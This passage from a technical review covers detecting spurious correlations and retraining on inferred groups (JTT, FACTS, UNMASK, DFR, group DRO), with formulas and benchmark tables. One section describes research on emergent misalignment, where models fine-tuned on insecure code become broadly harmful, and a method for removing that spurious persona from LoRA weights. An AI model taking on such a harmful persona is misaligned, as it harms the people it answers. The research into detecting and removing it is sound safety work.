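4. Among flagged samples with correct labels and clear core features, look for a shared context that is more common in another class. Samples with such a context are probably bias-conflicting and worth upweighting.
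5. Do not upweight samples just because their core features are unclear. If they have their own class's usual attribute, try training without them.
6. Run at least one control, with placebo edits, random marks or random samples.
7. After retraining, run the detector again and compare accuracy on every inferred group, including combinations of attributes, with the accuracy before.

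## Identify the feature behind the flagged samples

A list of flagged samples shows where a model has trouble, but not why. To identify a bias, someone has to name a feature that the samples share, show that the model relies on it, and judge that it is not part of the label's meaning. For example, SPARE's clusters on Restricted ImageNet became informative only when researchers noticed green leaves in the images and used heat maps to check that the network relied on them.

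This works even if many of the flagged samples lack the feature. JTT's error set on Waterbirds includes 185 waterbirds, of which only 49 are on land, so a reviewer who looked at ten of them would see about seven on the usual water background. The land background stands out only when the reviewer compares flagged waterbirds with unflagged ones, because 26% of the flagged waterbirds have it and 0.8% of the unflagged ones do.

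### Slices of similar images

*FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) looks for *slices*, sets of images that share a label and an attribute. The name stands for "first amplify correlations and then slice".

The first stage trains a reference model on balanced classes with a strong penalty on large weights, so that it learns the spurious attribute and little else. JTT limits its model in a similar way, but FACTS has a rule for choosing the strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, without group labels. For each $\lambda$, it takes the model at its highest training accuracy and computes

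$$\sigma(\lambda) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|} \sum_{c \in \mathcal{Y}} \mathrm{Var}_{(x,y) \in D_c}\left[\,p_\lambda(y \mid x)\,\right],$$

where $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of classes, $D_c$ the samples in class $c$ and $p_\lambda(y \mid x)$ the probability of the correct label. It then keeps the $\lambda$ with the largest value. A model that gives the correct label a probability of 1 on 95% of a class and 0 on the other 5% has a variance of 0.0475, while a model that has memorized every label has a variance of zero. However, a model that confidently misclassified a random half of the class would have a variance of 0.25, so a large value does not prove that the model relies on a spurious attribute.

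The second stage divides the held-out images of each class into 36 slices by fitting a mixture model. It represents image $i$ by the biased model's outputs $b_i$ and by an embedding $z_i$ from CLIP, and maximizes

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\, P(z_i \mid S_j)\, P(b_i \mid S_j)^{\alpha},$$

where $S_j$ means that the image belongs to slice $j$ and $\alpha$ sets the influence of the biased model. The CLIP term groups images with similar content, and the other term separates images that the bias helps from images that it misleads.

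FACTS sorts the slices by accuracy, lowest first, and shows a reviewer the ten most typical images from each. To suggest names for the slices, Yenamandra and colleagues caption these images and extract the frequent words. In a dataset where birds usually appear on grass, this produced "birds: water" and "birds: sunset". The closest category to sunset in the dataset's own annotations is dim lighting, so "birds: sunset" is probably too narrow. Collecting more sunset photographs in response might leave the model just as bad at recognizing birds in other dim scenes.

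The measure of success is *precision@10*. For each true bias-conflicting slice $s_i$, it takes the discovered slice $\hat s_j$ that matches best and computes $P_{10}$, the share of that slice's ten most typical images that belong to $s_i$. With $l$ true slices,

$$\text{Precision@10} = \frac{1}{l} \sum_{i=1}^{l} \max_j P_{10}(s_i, \hat s_j).$$

Taking the maximum requires the true group labels to pick the best match. A high score therefore means that at least one of the 36 slices per class is pure, but a reviewer still has to find it.

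NICO++ is harder by this measure than Waterbirds and CelebA, which are easy. It has photographs of six classes in six contexts, and each context appears with one particular class in 75%, 90% or 95% of its images, depending on the version. This leaves five bias-conflicting slices per class. FACTS scored about 60% on NICO++, compared with about 25% for Domino, an earlier method that clusters CLIP embeddings together with an ordinary model's predictions. On the 95% version, using only the biased model's outputs gave 58% and using only CLIP gave 38%, so most of the gain comes from the biased model.

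The slices are more useful for naming a feature than for retraining. Average recall on the 95% version was 34% (15% for Domino), so even the best-matching slice missed most of its group. FACTS also assumes that no image has more than one spurious attribute, but every image in UrbanCars has two.

### Hide what the model ignores

CLIP embeds the whole image, including parts that had no effect on the classifier. *ViG-Bias* (Marani, Hanini and colleagues, 2024) hides those parts before any embedding or captioning. It computes a heat map with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a network's last convolutional layer to find the regions that raise the score of a class, and keeps only the regions above a threshold. On CelebA, Marani and colleagues confirmed that a biased model's heat maps tended to overlap more with the face, which reveals gender, than with the hair.

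The table gives precision@10. The first two rows come from Yenamandra and colleagues, and the last two from Marani and colleagues, who reran FACTS.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++, 75% | NICO++, 90% | NICO++, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 100% | 90% | 24% | 25% | 27% |
| FACTS | 100% | 90% | 56% | 60% | 62% |
| FACTS, second run | 100% | 100% | 55.0% | 60.8% | 61.0% |
| FACTS with ViG-Bias | 100% | 100% | 60.0% | 66.7% | 65.0% |

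CelebA has one bias-conflicting slice, so the difference between 90% and 100% is one image. On NICO++, the measure covers 300 images (ten for each of 30 slices), and masking adds 12 to 18 correct ones, a modest gain. Marani and colleagues also tuned the threshold for each dataset. Masking hardly helped Domino on NICO++, where it stayed at 24% to 25%.

They also applied masking to Bias-to-Text, which captions the misclassified images and ranks each keyword $k$ by

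$$s(k) = \mathrm{sim}(k, D_{\text{wrong}}) - \mathrm{sim}(k, D_{\text{correct}}),$$

the difference between its CLIP similarity to the misclassified images and to the correctly classified ones. Precision rose from 92% to 97% on Waterbirds and from 64% to 70% on CelebA. The subtraction matters for naming, because a word like "bird" describes both sets equally well and so gets a score near zero.

### Count what the captions mention

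Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, make a similar comparison without class labels. They audit models that rank images by how well each one matches a text query, so their method looks for features that push an image up or down the ranking:

1. Caption every image, extract the objects, descriptions and settings that the caption mentions, and merge synonyms such as "TV" and "television". These are the *entities*.
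2. Rank the images with the model under audit and select the top $k$.
3. For each entity $e$, subtract its frequency in all the images from its frequency in the top $k$. Keep the entity if resampling the images shows that the difference is unlikely to be chance.

A captioner overlooks some things and invents others. Suppose that it mentions $e$ in a share $\alpha_e$ of the images that contain it and a share $\beta_e$ of those that do not. Parent and colleagues show that the expected difference is then

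$$\Delta_{\text{obs}}(e) = (\alpha_e - \beta_e)\, \Delta_{\text{true}}(e).$$

If a captioner mentions a smile in 60% of smiling faces and 10% of others, a true difference of 20 points shrinks to 10 but keeps its sign. This holds only if the captioner is equally accurate on the top-ranked images and the rest. If half of the images in both sets contained water, but the captioner noticed it in 80% of the top-ranked ones and 60% overall, a 10-point difference would appear where none existed.

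The main measure of success is how well the entities predict the model's ranking. Parent and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether an image was in the top 5% of the ranking, using its CLIP similarity to 16 entities. The area under the ROC curve averaged 0.93 over six queries, which means that, on average, a random top-ranked image scored higher than a random other image 93% of the time. An adapted version of Domino scored between 0.72 and 0.86. But an entity can predict the ranking without being spurious, as "bracelet" could for the query "jewelry", because it is relevant to the query.

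The Waterbirds check is weak. Parent and colleagues ran the pipeline on the test images and found that "water", "ocean", "trees" and "forest" were among the frequent entities. This shows that the captioner detects backgrounds, but not that any model uses them. A better test would have compared how often water appears in the top-ranked images for "waterbird" with how often it appears in the whole set.

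Their experiment with grayscale images is much stronger. They converted a random half of a set of television photographs to grayscale and ranked the set by the query "expensive". None of the top 20 images was in grayscale, which has about a one in a million chance of happening at random. When they removed the "black-and-white" direction from the query's embedding, grayscale images returned to roughly their normal share. Because they chose which images to convert at random, no other feature of the photographs is likely to explain the result.

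The same counting would work on flagged samples if we compared the flagged images of a class, instead of the top $k$, with the unflagged images of that class. For JTT's error set, a captioner with $\alpha_e = 0.8$ and $\beta_e = 0.1$ would still mention land backgrounds about 18 percentage points more often for the flagged waterbirds than for the unflagged ones, although most of the flagged waterbirds are on water.

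### Turn the name into a test

A name such as "birds: sunset" doesn't specify exactly which samples it covers. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, require every candidate feature in a text dataset to be a short program that returns true or false. They can then count the feature, remove it and check that it is gone. On MultiNLI, they proceeded as follows:

1. They showed GPT-4o 5,000 sentence pairs in batches of 40, without labels, and asked for surface patterns with a program for each. This gave 625 candidates.
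2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked each program against its description, and GPT-4o rewrote the faulty ones. Removing failures and near-duplicates left 172.
3. They tested whether each pattern was associated with a label, repeated the test on a held-out 30% of the pairs, and selected the ten best patterns.
4. They took pairs that contain the pattern but have a different label, which are the bias-conflicting samples for that pattern, and checked whether the model predicted the associated label unusually often.
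5. GPT-4o rewrote pairs to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The program confirmed the removal, and Qwen3-32B judged the label without seeing the original one.

Step 3 measures association by the odds ratio, which has to be at least 1.5. The published figures imply that negation words occur in the second sentence of 31.6% of contradictions and about 14% of other pairs. The odds are 0.46 and 0.16, so the ratio is about 2.9. Step 5 measures the change in the model's probability for the associated label $y_k$ when the edited pair $x'_j$ replaces the original $x_j$:

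$$\Delta p_j = p(y_k \mid x'_j) - p(y_k \mid x_j).$$

A feature counts as verified if the probability falls by more than 3 points on average and the fall is significant at the 1% level.

All ten patterns passed step 4 on both models that Ravuru and Srivastava tested, but step 5 verified only nine on BERT and six on RoBERTa. The verified patterns include word overlap for entailment and negation for contradiction, which researchers already knew about. RoBERTa hardly reacted to three patterns that BERT used, including one that pairs "and" or "but" in the first sentence with "never" or "always" in the second. A feature that explains one model's mistakes may be irrelevant to another model trained on the same data.

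The pattern that failed on both models pairs a word like "always" in the first sentence with one like "never" in the second, and it has the highest odds ratio, at 10. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong association doesn't guarantee that a model uses the pattern, but they had only 27 usable edits. The average drop was 7.4 points, nearly the same as the 7.9 points for negation in general, and they calculated that the test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they measured, so the result is inconclusive.

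The edits can also create effects of their own. A human reviewer checked 50 accepted edits from MultiNLI and judged that five failed to preserve the label, typically because the rewriting softened the original (for example, by replacing "never" with "rarely"). Ravuru and Srivastava call these five cases borderline. Turning a contradiction into a neutral pair should lower the probability of "contradiction" even in a perfect model. If 10% of the edits did this, the average could fall by up to 10 points, comparable to many of the reported drops (6.7 to 15.0 points). RoBERTa's small response to the same edits suggests that label changes don't explain why BERT reacted to the three patterns that only BERT used.

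### What the intervention cannot decide

On CivilComments, all ten patterns passed on both models. Six contain names of religions, races or sexual orientations, and together they cover all eight identities in the human annotations except "male" and "female". Another consists of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing the insults had the largest effect, lowering BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points. This shows that the model uses insults, but a person has to decide whether it should, because insults are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic.

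Ravuru and Srivastava present a test on movie reviews as evidence that verification rejects features that belong to the task. None of the 13 patterns passed, and most were lists of words like "terrible" and "brilliant". They explain that such words express the sentiment itself, but that explanation would also apply to insults, which did pass. A simpler explanation is that a negative review must stay negative after the edit, so it keeps or gains other negative wording and the model's prediction barely changes. No single list of words is then necessary for the prediction, although the model may rely on all of them.

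A large effect can also come from another feature in the same comment. When a comment contains several patterns, the standard edit removes them together, so part of the 43-point drop for religious words may come from removing insults. In a stricter test that removed one pattern at a time, nine of the ten patterns still passed on BERT.

The verified patterns can also define groups. Ravuru and Srivastava used them for *deep feature reweighting* (DFR), which retrains only a network's last layer on balanced groups. Worst-group accuracy on CivilComments rose from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. Kirichenko and colleagues, who published DFR, had reached 70.1% with human group labels, so the automatic groups did about as well without demographic annotation. Part of the gain may come from balancing the labels, which works well by itself on this dataset. But groups based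 on single words that passed the same statistical tests reached only 68.2% with the same retraining, so the choice of patterns seems to matter too. Excluding the pattern that failed the stricter test made little difference for BERT (71.8% against 70.7%, with standard deviations of two to three points).

Reading the programs is worthwhile because their names can be inaccurate. The one called "contradictory absolute terms" returns true whenever exactly one of the two sentences contains "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere", so it detects one-sided negation, whether or not the other sentence contains an absolute term.

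Ravuru and Srivastava also applied steps 1 to 3 to RewardBench 2, a set of preferred and rejected answers for testing *reward models*, which score the answers of language models. Long answers and bullet points were associated with rejection in one part of the data, and the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" was associated with preference in the mathematics part. In the safety part, the strongest pattern was a refusal in reply to a prompt about personal information, which may be what the annotators wanted. Ravuru and Srivastava didn't test any reward model, so these associations aren't evidence that a model uses the patterns.

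### Read the factor from the weights

All of these methods compare samples that have a feature with samples that lack it. Fine-tuning data for a language model may not include both kinds. If every example of insecure code comes from a prompt that asks for hidden flaws, then every example combines a task (writing the code) with a persona (someone who conceals harm). Betley and colleagues (2025) found that a model fine-tuned on such code became harmful on unrelated topics, which they called *emergent misalignment*. The misalignment did not appear when the prompts asked for the same code for an educational purpose, which suggests that the persona causes it rather than the code.

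Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, look for the persona in the weights instead. They fine-tune with LoRA, which adds a low-rank matrix $\Delta W$ to the existing weights at several places in the network. At each place, they take the top left and right singular vectors of $\Delta W$, $u_1$ and $v_1$, which describe the largest single component of the change. Three assumptions connect this component to the spurious factor:

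- *The factor is coherent.* It pushes the weights in the same direction, $u_S v_S^\top$, in every example, and only the strength varies. The average strength is $\bar\alpha_S$.
- *The task is complex.* Its average gradient, $\mu_T$, is spread over $r_T$ directions of roughly equal size, because the task involves many different skills.
- *The factor is surprising.* The original model did not expect the factor to accompany the task, so $\bar\alpha_S$ is much larger than the size of $\mu_T$.

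Let $R$ be the ratio of $\bar\alpha_S$ to the size of $\mu_T$. Let $m$ be the product of $|u_1 \cdot u_S|$ and $|v_1 \cdot v_S|$, which is 1 when the singular vectors match the factor exactly. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that

$$1 - m \le \frac{2}{R\sqrt{r_T}} + \varepsilon_N.$$

With $N$ examples and random variation of size $\tau$ in the task gradients, $\varepsilon_N$ is at most of the order of $\tau/(\bar\alpha_S\sqrt{N})$. More data shrinks this term but not the rest of the bound. If the factor is five times as strong as the task and the task has 16 directions, $m$ is at least $0.90 - \varepsilon_N$, but the bound guarantees nothing if the two are equally strong and the task has four directions.

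To remove the factor, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues discard the first fine-tune and start again, subtracting the component along $u_1 v_1^\top$ from every gradient. The model keeps whatever it already knew about the factor but cannot learn to rely on it more in that direction. They report three experiments:

| Fine-tuning data | Unwanted effect | Result of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code (32-billion-parameter model) | Harmful answers on other topics | No misalignment left, 98% of task performance kept |
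| Bad medical advice (1.5-billion-parameter model) | Harmful answers on other topics | Misalignment about five times lower |
| Financial advice from right-leaning Reddit posts | Rightward drift on political topics | Drift more than halved, better financial advice |

These results are indirect evidence that the method found the right direction, and they come from cases where the researchers knew what effect to look for. In a new case, a practitioner has to work out what the singular vectors represent. Every weight change has a top singular vector, so the method returns one even when its assumptions fail. The bound then guarantees nothing, which Gilligan-Lee and colleagues consider an advantage, but a practitioner can't calculate the bound without already knowing the factor. If the task were narrow, such as always answering in one format, the top vector could represent the task itself. Gilligan-Lee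 and colleagues therefore leave it to "domain-informed judgment" whether the vectors represent something worth removing. A practitioner could inform that judgment by strengthening or weakening the component and comparing the model's answers on unrelated topics.

### Patterns that nobody can name

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), a detection tool that clusters the heat maps of many images. A person then has to work out which feature the model used in each cluster and give the whole cluster a group label. They used small image datasets with very strong correlations that also held in the validation data, to imitate fields such as medical diagnosis. They ran the correction methods that need group labels twice, once with the true labels and once with the labels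 from SpRAy.

SpRAy performed poorly when features were complex or the groups were severely imbalanced. Such imbalance is common when a spurious correlation is strong, and a handful of bias-conflicting images may be too few to form a cluster. Delzer and Bender conclude that the need for group labels still makes many correction methods hard to use in practice. Their result covers only one tool, so it does not show how well error lists or loss histories would work on the same data.

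Some patterns would escape a reviewer even in a perfect cluster. Marani and colleagues note that masking cannot isolate a change that affects the whole image, such as noise or a shift in brightness from a different scanner. Captions rarely mention these changes, so a method that counts words would miss them too. In text, Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that a true-or-false program cannot capture topic or style. In one part of RewardBench 2, none of 95 candidates passed the statistical tests, and Ravuru and Srivastava could not tell whether the data contained no surface patterns or only patterns that their programs cannot express.

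Measurements and records can reveal some features that are hard to describe in words. Brightness, sharpness, noise level, file size and text length are all easy to compute, and a practitioner can compare their distributions between flagged and unflagged samples of the same class. The same comparison works for the device, site, date or annotator, if these were recorded. A practitioner can also train a small classifier to tell flagged from unflagged samples within a class and test it on held-out samples. If it still succeeds when given only the corners of the images, or only heavily blurred copies, that narrows down where the pattern lies. If the classifier does no better than chance, the flagged samples may be mostly random label errors.

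Retraining can use a group of flagged samples even if nobody has identified the feature they share. But then nobody can judge whether the model is learning to stop using a shortcut or a legitimate feature, so it makes sense to test the retrained model on data from another source before relying on it.

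## Retrain on the inferred groups and measure the gain

Detection splits each class into flagged and unflagged samples. Retraining has to give the flagged samples more influence, and the methods differ in how they weight the samples and how much of the network they retrain.

### Setting the weights

Take a class of 1,000 images, 950 bias-aligned and 50 bias-conflicting, and suppose that the detector flags exactly those 50.

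- **Upsampling**, which JTT uses, counts each flagged image $\lambda$ times and every other image once. The two groups have equal total weight at $\lambda = 950/50 = 19$.
- **Equal sampling** gives each image in inferred group $g$ the weight $c_g = 1/(k\pi_g)$, where $k$ is the number of groups and $\pi_g$ the group's share of the data. The weights here are 10 and 0.53, again a ratio of 19, but the group sizes determine the ratio and nobody has to tune it.
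- **Downsampling** keeps the 50 flagged images and 50 random others, and discards the remaining 900.
- **Group DRO** derives the weights from the losses. In its simplest form, it multiplies each group's weight by $\exp(\eta L_g)$ after every step and rescales the weights to sum to 1. With $\eta = 0.01$ and losses of 2.0 and 0.1, the flagged group's relative weight grows by 1.9% per step, or nearly sevenfold in 100 steps.

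*Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) proves that equal sampling and downsampling lead to the same classifier when data are unlimited. With limited data, it found that downsampling gave much more variable results. Upsampling keeps all the data but lengthens training. With JTT's published error set and $\lambda = 100$, one pass through Waterbirds uses about 30,000 images instead of 4,795.

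Group DRO can put too much weight on the wrong group. In an experiment in *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023), two groups had 450 samples each and a third had 100, and 20% of the labels in one of the large groups were wrong. The model could not fit the wrong labels, so that group always had the highest loss, and group DRO ended up training only on it. An inferred group that collects label errors could have the same effect. Group DRO can also overfit small groups. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen, 2023) addresses this by training the features and the classification layer on separate parts of the data.

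### Retraining only the last layer

Most of the network may not need retraining. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds by ERM and tested it on birds against a plain gray background. Its worst-group accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 73.8% on the ordinary test images. A network trained without any bias-conflicting images scored 94% on gray backgrounds and 38.4% on the ordinary images. Both networks had learned to recognize the birds, but their last layers gave too much weight to the background.

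Deep feature reweighting (DFR) therefore replaces only that layer:

1. Train a network by ERM on all the data and freeze everything except the last layer.
2. Build a balanced set by keeping the whole of the smallest group and drawing equally many samples from each of the others.
3. Fit a new last layer by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero. Repeat this with ten random balanced sets and average the resulting weights.

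When the balanced sets came from validation data with true group labels, DFR's worst-group accuracy was 92.9% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA, 74.7% on MultiNLI and 70.1% on CivilComments. It was more than a percentage point below group DRO only on MultiNLI. The penalty's strength is the only setting to tune, and the refit takes minutes even on a dataset the size of ImageNet. But DFR can only reweight features the network already has. When Kirichenko and colleagues used it to make an ImageNet model rely on shape instead of texture, the share of decisions based on shape rose from 21% to 34%, compared with 81% for a whole network trained on images without the usual textures.

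*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) notes that DFR still needs a small group-labeled set for its best results. Inferred groups can replace those labels, but the network should not have trained on the samples already. When Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues ran DFR on balanced training data with true groups, it reached only 80.1% on CelebA. In most of Delzer and Bender's tests, DFR had only eight training images per group, and the network usually classified all 32 correctly before DFR began, so the loss was almost zero and DFR had little to correct. On a medical dataset with 93 images per group, where the network started at 81.6% on the balanced set, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%. It is therefore worth holding back part of the training data before the first stage and inferring groups on that part, for example with XRM.

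Stromberg and colleagues use the frozen features for detection as well. Their method, RAD, fits a heavily penalized linear classifier to the features, flags the samples that classifier gets wrong, and refits the last layer with those samples upweighted.

### How detection errors carry over

Let $P$ be the detection precision within a class and $M$ the share of its unflagged samples that are bias-conflicting. Equal sampling draws half of the class from each inferred group, so the share of bias-conflicting samples in training becomes

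$$s = \frac{P + M}{2}.$$

The table applies this to the class of 1,000 images and shows the $\lambda$ at which upsampling would weight the true groups equally.

| Detector | Share after equal sampling | Balancing $\lambda$ | Bias-conflicting images upweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 50% | 19 | 50 |
| 25 missed | 51% | 37 | 25 |
| 25 false alarms | 33% | 37 | 50 |
| 50 false alarms | 25% | none | 50 |

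For upsampling, 25 misses and 25 false alarms upset the balance equally, since $\lambda = 37$ corrects either. But the misses leave only 25 distinct images to provide nearly all the evidence against the spurious attribute, and a network can memorize 25 images more easily than 50. A larger $\lambda$ restores their weight without adding variety. This is a good reason to expect a miss to do more harm than a false alarm, as Kumar argues.

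The rule fails when the weights are fixed, because nothing then compensates for the false alarms. Stromberg and colleagues analyze this case by flipping the recorded attribute of each sample with probability $p$. If each of the two bias-conflicting groups makes up a share $\pi_0$ of the data, each group recorded as bias-conflicting has the share

$$\pi_0^{(p)} = (1-p)\,\pi_0 + p\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \pi_0\right),$$

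and the true share of each bias-conflicting group after balancing is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,\pi_0}{4\,\pi_0^{(p)}} + \frac{p\,\pi_0}{4\left(\frac{1}{2} - \pi_0^{(p)}\right)}.$$

When 5% of all samples are bias-conflicting ($\pi_0 = 0.025$), an error rate of 5% reduces their combined share after balancing from 50% to 25%. The share falls to 16% at an error rate of 10%, and to 9% at 20%. At the 5% error rate, recall is still 95%, but there are so many bias-aligned samples that the ones misidentified as bias-conflicting are as numerous as the correct detections. For a linear classifier on idealized features, Stromberg and colleagues prove that worst-group accuracy declines smoothly to ERM's level as the error rate $p$ approaches 50%.

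Kumar's blur results fit this account. With equal sampling, bias-conflicting images made up 18% of the landbirds and 26% of the waterbirds. Retraining helped landbirds on water less than waterbirds on land, although the detector had flagged more of the landbirds on water.

The rule also fails when precision within a class is 50% or less and the classes need an even split, because no $\lambda$ can produce that split. Mislabeled samples are a third exception, because upweighting them teaches the model the wrong labels.

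### JTT's removal and swap tests

False alarms can even improve worst-group accuracy. Liu and colleagues changed JTT's error set on Waterbirds in two ways and retrained each time. Removing all the waterbirds on water, which are false alarms, lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing each image in the original error set with a random one from the same true group gave 86%.

Removing these images probably hurt because, without them, $\lambda = 100$ reverses the correlation between bird and background. With them, 75% of waterbirds and 64% of landbirds are on water in the second training run, so the background is nearly useless for telling the classes apart, although neither class is evenly split. An even split within each class is sufficient to make the background uninformative but not necessary, so JTT can succeed when only 26% of the waterbirds it flags are bias-conflicting.

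The swap test suggests that the mix of groups matters more than the particular images. It provides little evidence about waterbirds on land, however, because the error set already contains 49 of the 56, so any replacement set of 49 must include at least 42 of the same images. When Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues ran JTT three times, its worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so the six-point drop is suggestive, but the smaller one is within random variation.

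### One set of groups, three retraining methods

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues also varied the retraining on Waterbirds while using the same SPARE-inferred groups. The last column is calculated from their results for ERM (62.6%) and group DRO with true groups (89.9%).

| Retraining on SPARE's groups | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTT's upsampling | 86.2% | 92.0% | 86% |
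| Group DRO | 87.6% | 89.4% | 92% |
| SPARE's own sampling | 91.6% | 96.2% | 106% |

EIIL, which also retrains with group DRO, reached 83.5% in the same comparison. On this dataset, SPARE's groups therefore added about four points over EIIL's, and retraining with SPARE's sampling instead of group DRO added another four. With JTT's upsampling, replacing JTT's groups with SPARE's raised accuracy from 83.1% to 86.2%. This gain is 4.5 points in the paper's text but 3.1 in its tables, which is within the variation between runs.

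### The share of the gap closed

For JTT, Liu and colleagues report an average of 75% over four datasets. The individual shares vary a lot:

| Dataset | JTT, worst group | Share of the gap closed | Average accuracy lost, JTT | Average accuracy lost, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.7% | 75% | 4.0 points | 3.8 points |
| CelebA | 81.1% | 81% | 7.6 points | 2.7 points |
| MultiNLI | 72.6% | 48% | 3.8 points | 1.0 points |
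| CivilComments | 69.3% | 95% | 1.5 points | 3.7 points |

The share is highest on CivilComments, but it is least informative there because balancing the two labels does about as well without any detection. The share is lowest on MultiNLI, where JTT's error set was mostly noise.

Shares from different papers need more care, because both ends of the gap move. These are all Waterbirds results:

| Source and method | ERM | Method | With true groups | Share of the gap closed |
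|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, JTT | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% (group DRO) | 75% |
| Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, JTT | 62.6% | 83.1% | 89.9% (group DRO) | 75% |
| Kumar, blur | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% (equal sampling) | 82% |

Kumar's method closes a larger share of the gap than JTT but has a lower worst-group accuracy, 80.8%. That accuracy would close only 44% of the gap between Liu and colleagues' ERM and group DRO results. JTT's accuracy differs by 3.6 points between the two papers, but its share is the same, so dividing by each paper's own gap can still remove some of the differences between training setups.

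Tuning probably explains part of the spread in the reported ERM results. Liu and colleagues chose the settings of every method, including ERM, by worst-group validation accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues chose theirs by average validation accuracy and report 44.9% for ERM, while Kirichenko and colleagues report 74.9%. This 30-point difference is larger than the gap between ERM and group DRO in Liu and colleagues' results.

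Reported results for detection methods vary in the same way. For EIIL on Waterbirds, Creager and colleagues reported 78.7%, Han and Zou 77.2%, and Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues 83.5%, while Garg and colleagues list 87.3% from an earlier publication. Someone who wanted to show an improvement over EIIL could choose among baselines that span ten points.

### Why inferred groups can beat true ones

SPARE's 91.6% on Waterbirds is higher than the 89.9% for group DRO with true groups, but the two results use different groups and different retraining methods. When both sets of groups are retrained with group DRO, the true groups give 89.9% and the inferred groups give 87.6%. SPARE's result is also higher than the 86.3% for equal sampling with true groups, but SPARE gave small clusters much more weight than equal sampling does.

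Unreliable model selection can produce the same illusion. Delzer and Bender ran group DRO on a small CelebA dataset with smiling as the label and watermark opacity as the spurious attribute. Worst-group accuracy was 4.8% with the true groups and 40.8% with groups from SpRAy, the heat-map clustering tool. Each minority group had two validation images, so its validation accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. They consider this the most likely cause of such reversals.

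Inferred groups can also be more informative than recorded ones, as Creager and colleagues observed. A detector responds to what is difficult for a model, which may be more specific than an attribute such as "water". Human annotations can also contain errors. Stromberg and colleagues cite a study that found error rates of up to 40% in human class labels for images, and they suspect that attribute labels are about as noisy. They report that RAD outperformed methods using group annotations on several datasets once 5% of the annotations were wrong.

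### Comparisons that change only the labels

Delzer and Bender's study is useful here because they started from the same biased networks and ran the same corrections with both kinds of group label. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Dataset | Before | DFR, true | DFR, inferred | Group DRO, true | Group DRO, inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, both classes skewed | 1.8% | 4.8% | 5.0% | 50.3% | 49.0% |
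| Squares, one class skewed | 12.0% | 50.0% | 45.2% | 58.8% | 56.0% |
| CelebA, smiling | 7.3% | 34.1% | 18.8% | 4.8% | 40.8% |
| Camelyon17 | 42.1% | 60.5% | 57.5% | 75.6% | 38.6% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 59.3% |

In Squares, the brightness of a small square determines the label and the background brightness is spurious. In the medical datasets, the spurious attribute is the color cast from each hospital for Camelyon17 and follicle size for Follicles.

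True labels gave better results than inferred labels in eight of the ten comparisons. Inferred labels did almost as well on Squares, where SpRAy found the groups almost perfectly. On the smiling task, only six of the 30 images SpRAy assigned to one of the minority groups belonged there, and DFR's gain fell from 26.8 points with true labels to 11.5 with inferred ones. Even so, the comparison overstates how well inferred labels work, because Delzer and Bender left out four of their nine dataset versions where SpRAy's groups were too poor to use. They also outlined most clusters by hand, knowing what the spurious attribute was.

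Other recent comparisons are less controlled. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) chose every method's stopping point by worst-group accuracy, even for methods that train without group labels. This treats the methods equally but doesn't show how each would perform if no group labels were available. *SAGE* (2026) sorts methods by the labels they use and lists worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds of 92.9% for DFR, 88.5% for CnC (which needs validation group labels) and 88.7% for DISC (which needs none). The caption describes every result as the average of three runs, but the worst-group figures for DFR and CnC match those in Kirichenko and colleagues' 2022 paper, including the standard deviations. The differences in accuracy may therefore come from separate training setups as much as from the value of group labels.

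### The cost in average accuracy

Across Liu and colleagues' four datasets, JTT lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points, and group DRO with true group labels lowered it by 2.8. On MultiNLI, JTT raised accuracy by 4.7 points on the worst group, neutral pairs with negation. That group is 1% of the data, so the gain is about one more correct answer per 2,000 pairs. Average accuracy fell by 3.8 points, which is about one more error per 26 pairs. Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on how much worse a mistake on the rare group is than a mistake elsewhere.

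The drop in average accuracy also depends on how a paper weights the groups. Kumar reports that average accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 85.8% to 88.9% after retraining, but half of each kind of bird in the test set is on the unusual background. Weighting the same group accuracies by the training proportions gives a fall from 97.0% to 96.0%. Retraining with true groups raises the unweighted average further, to 92.3%, and lowers the weighted one further, to 95.3%. A practitioner should use the proportions expected in deployment, because the same retrained model can look better or worse than ERM depending on the weighting.

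## Choose the settings and decide how many group labels to buy

JTT trains without group labels, but you still have to choose when to stop training the reference model and how many times to repeat the flagged samples. For most published results, researchers tried many settings and kept the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels.

### The effect of tuning

Liu and colleagues measured how much this matters by tuning three methods twice, once for average validation accuracy and once for worst-group validation accuracy. These are the worst-group test accuracies:

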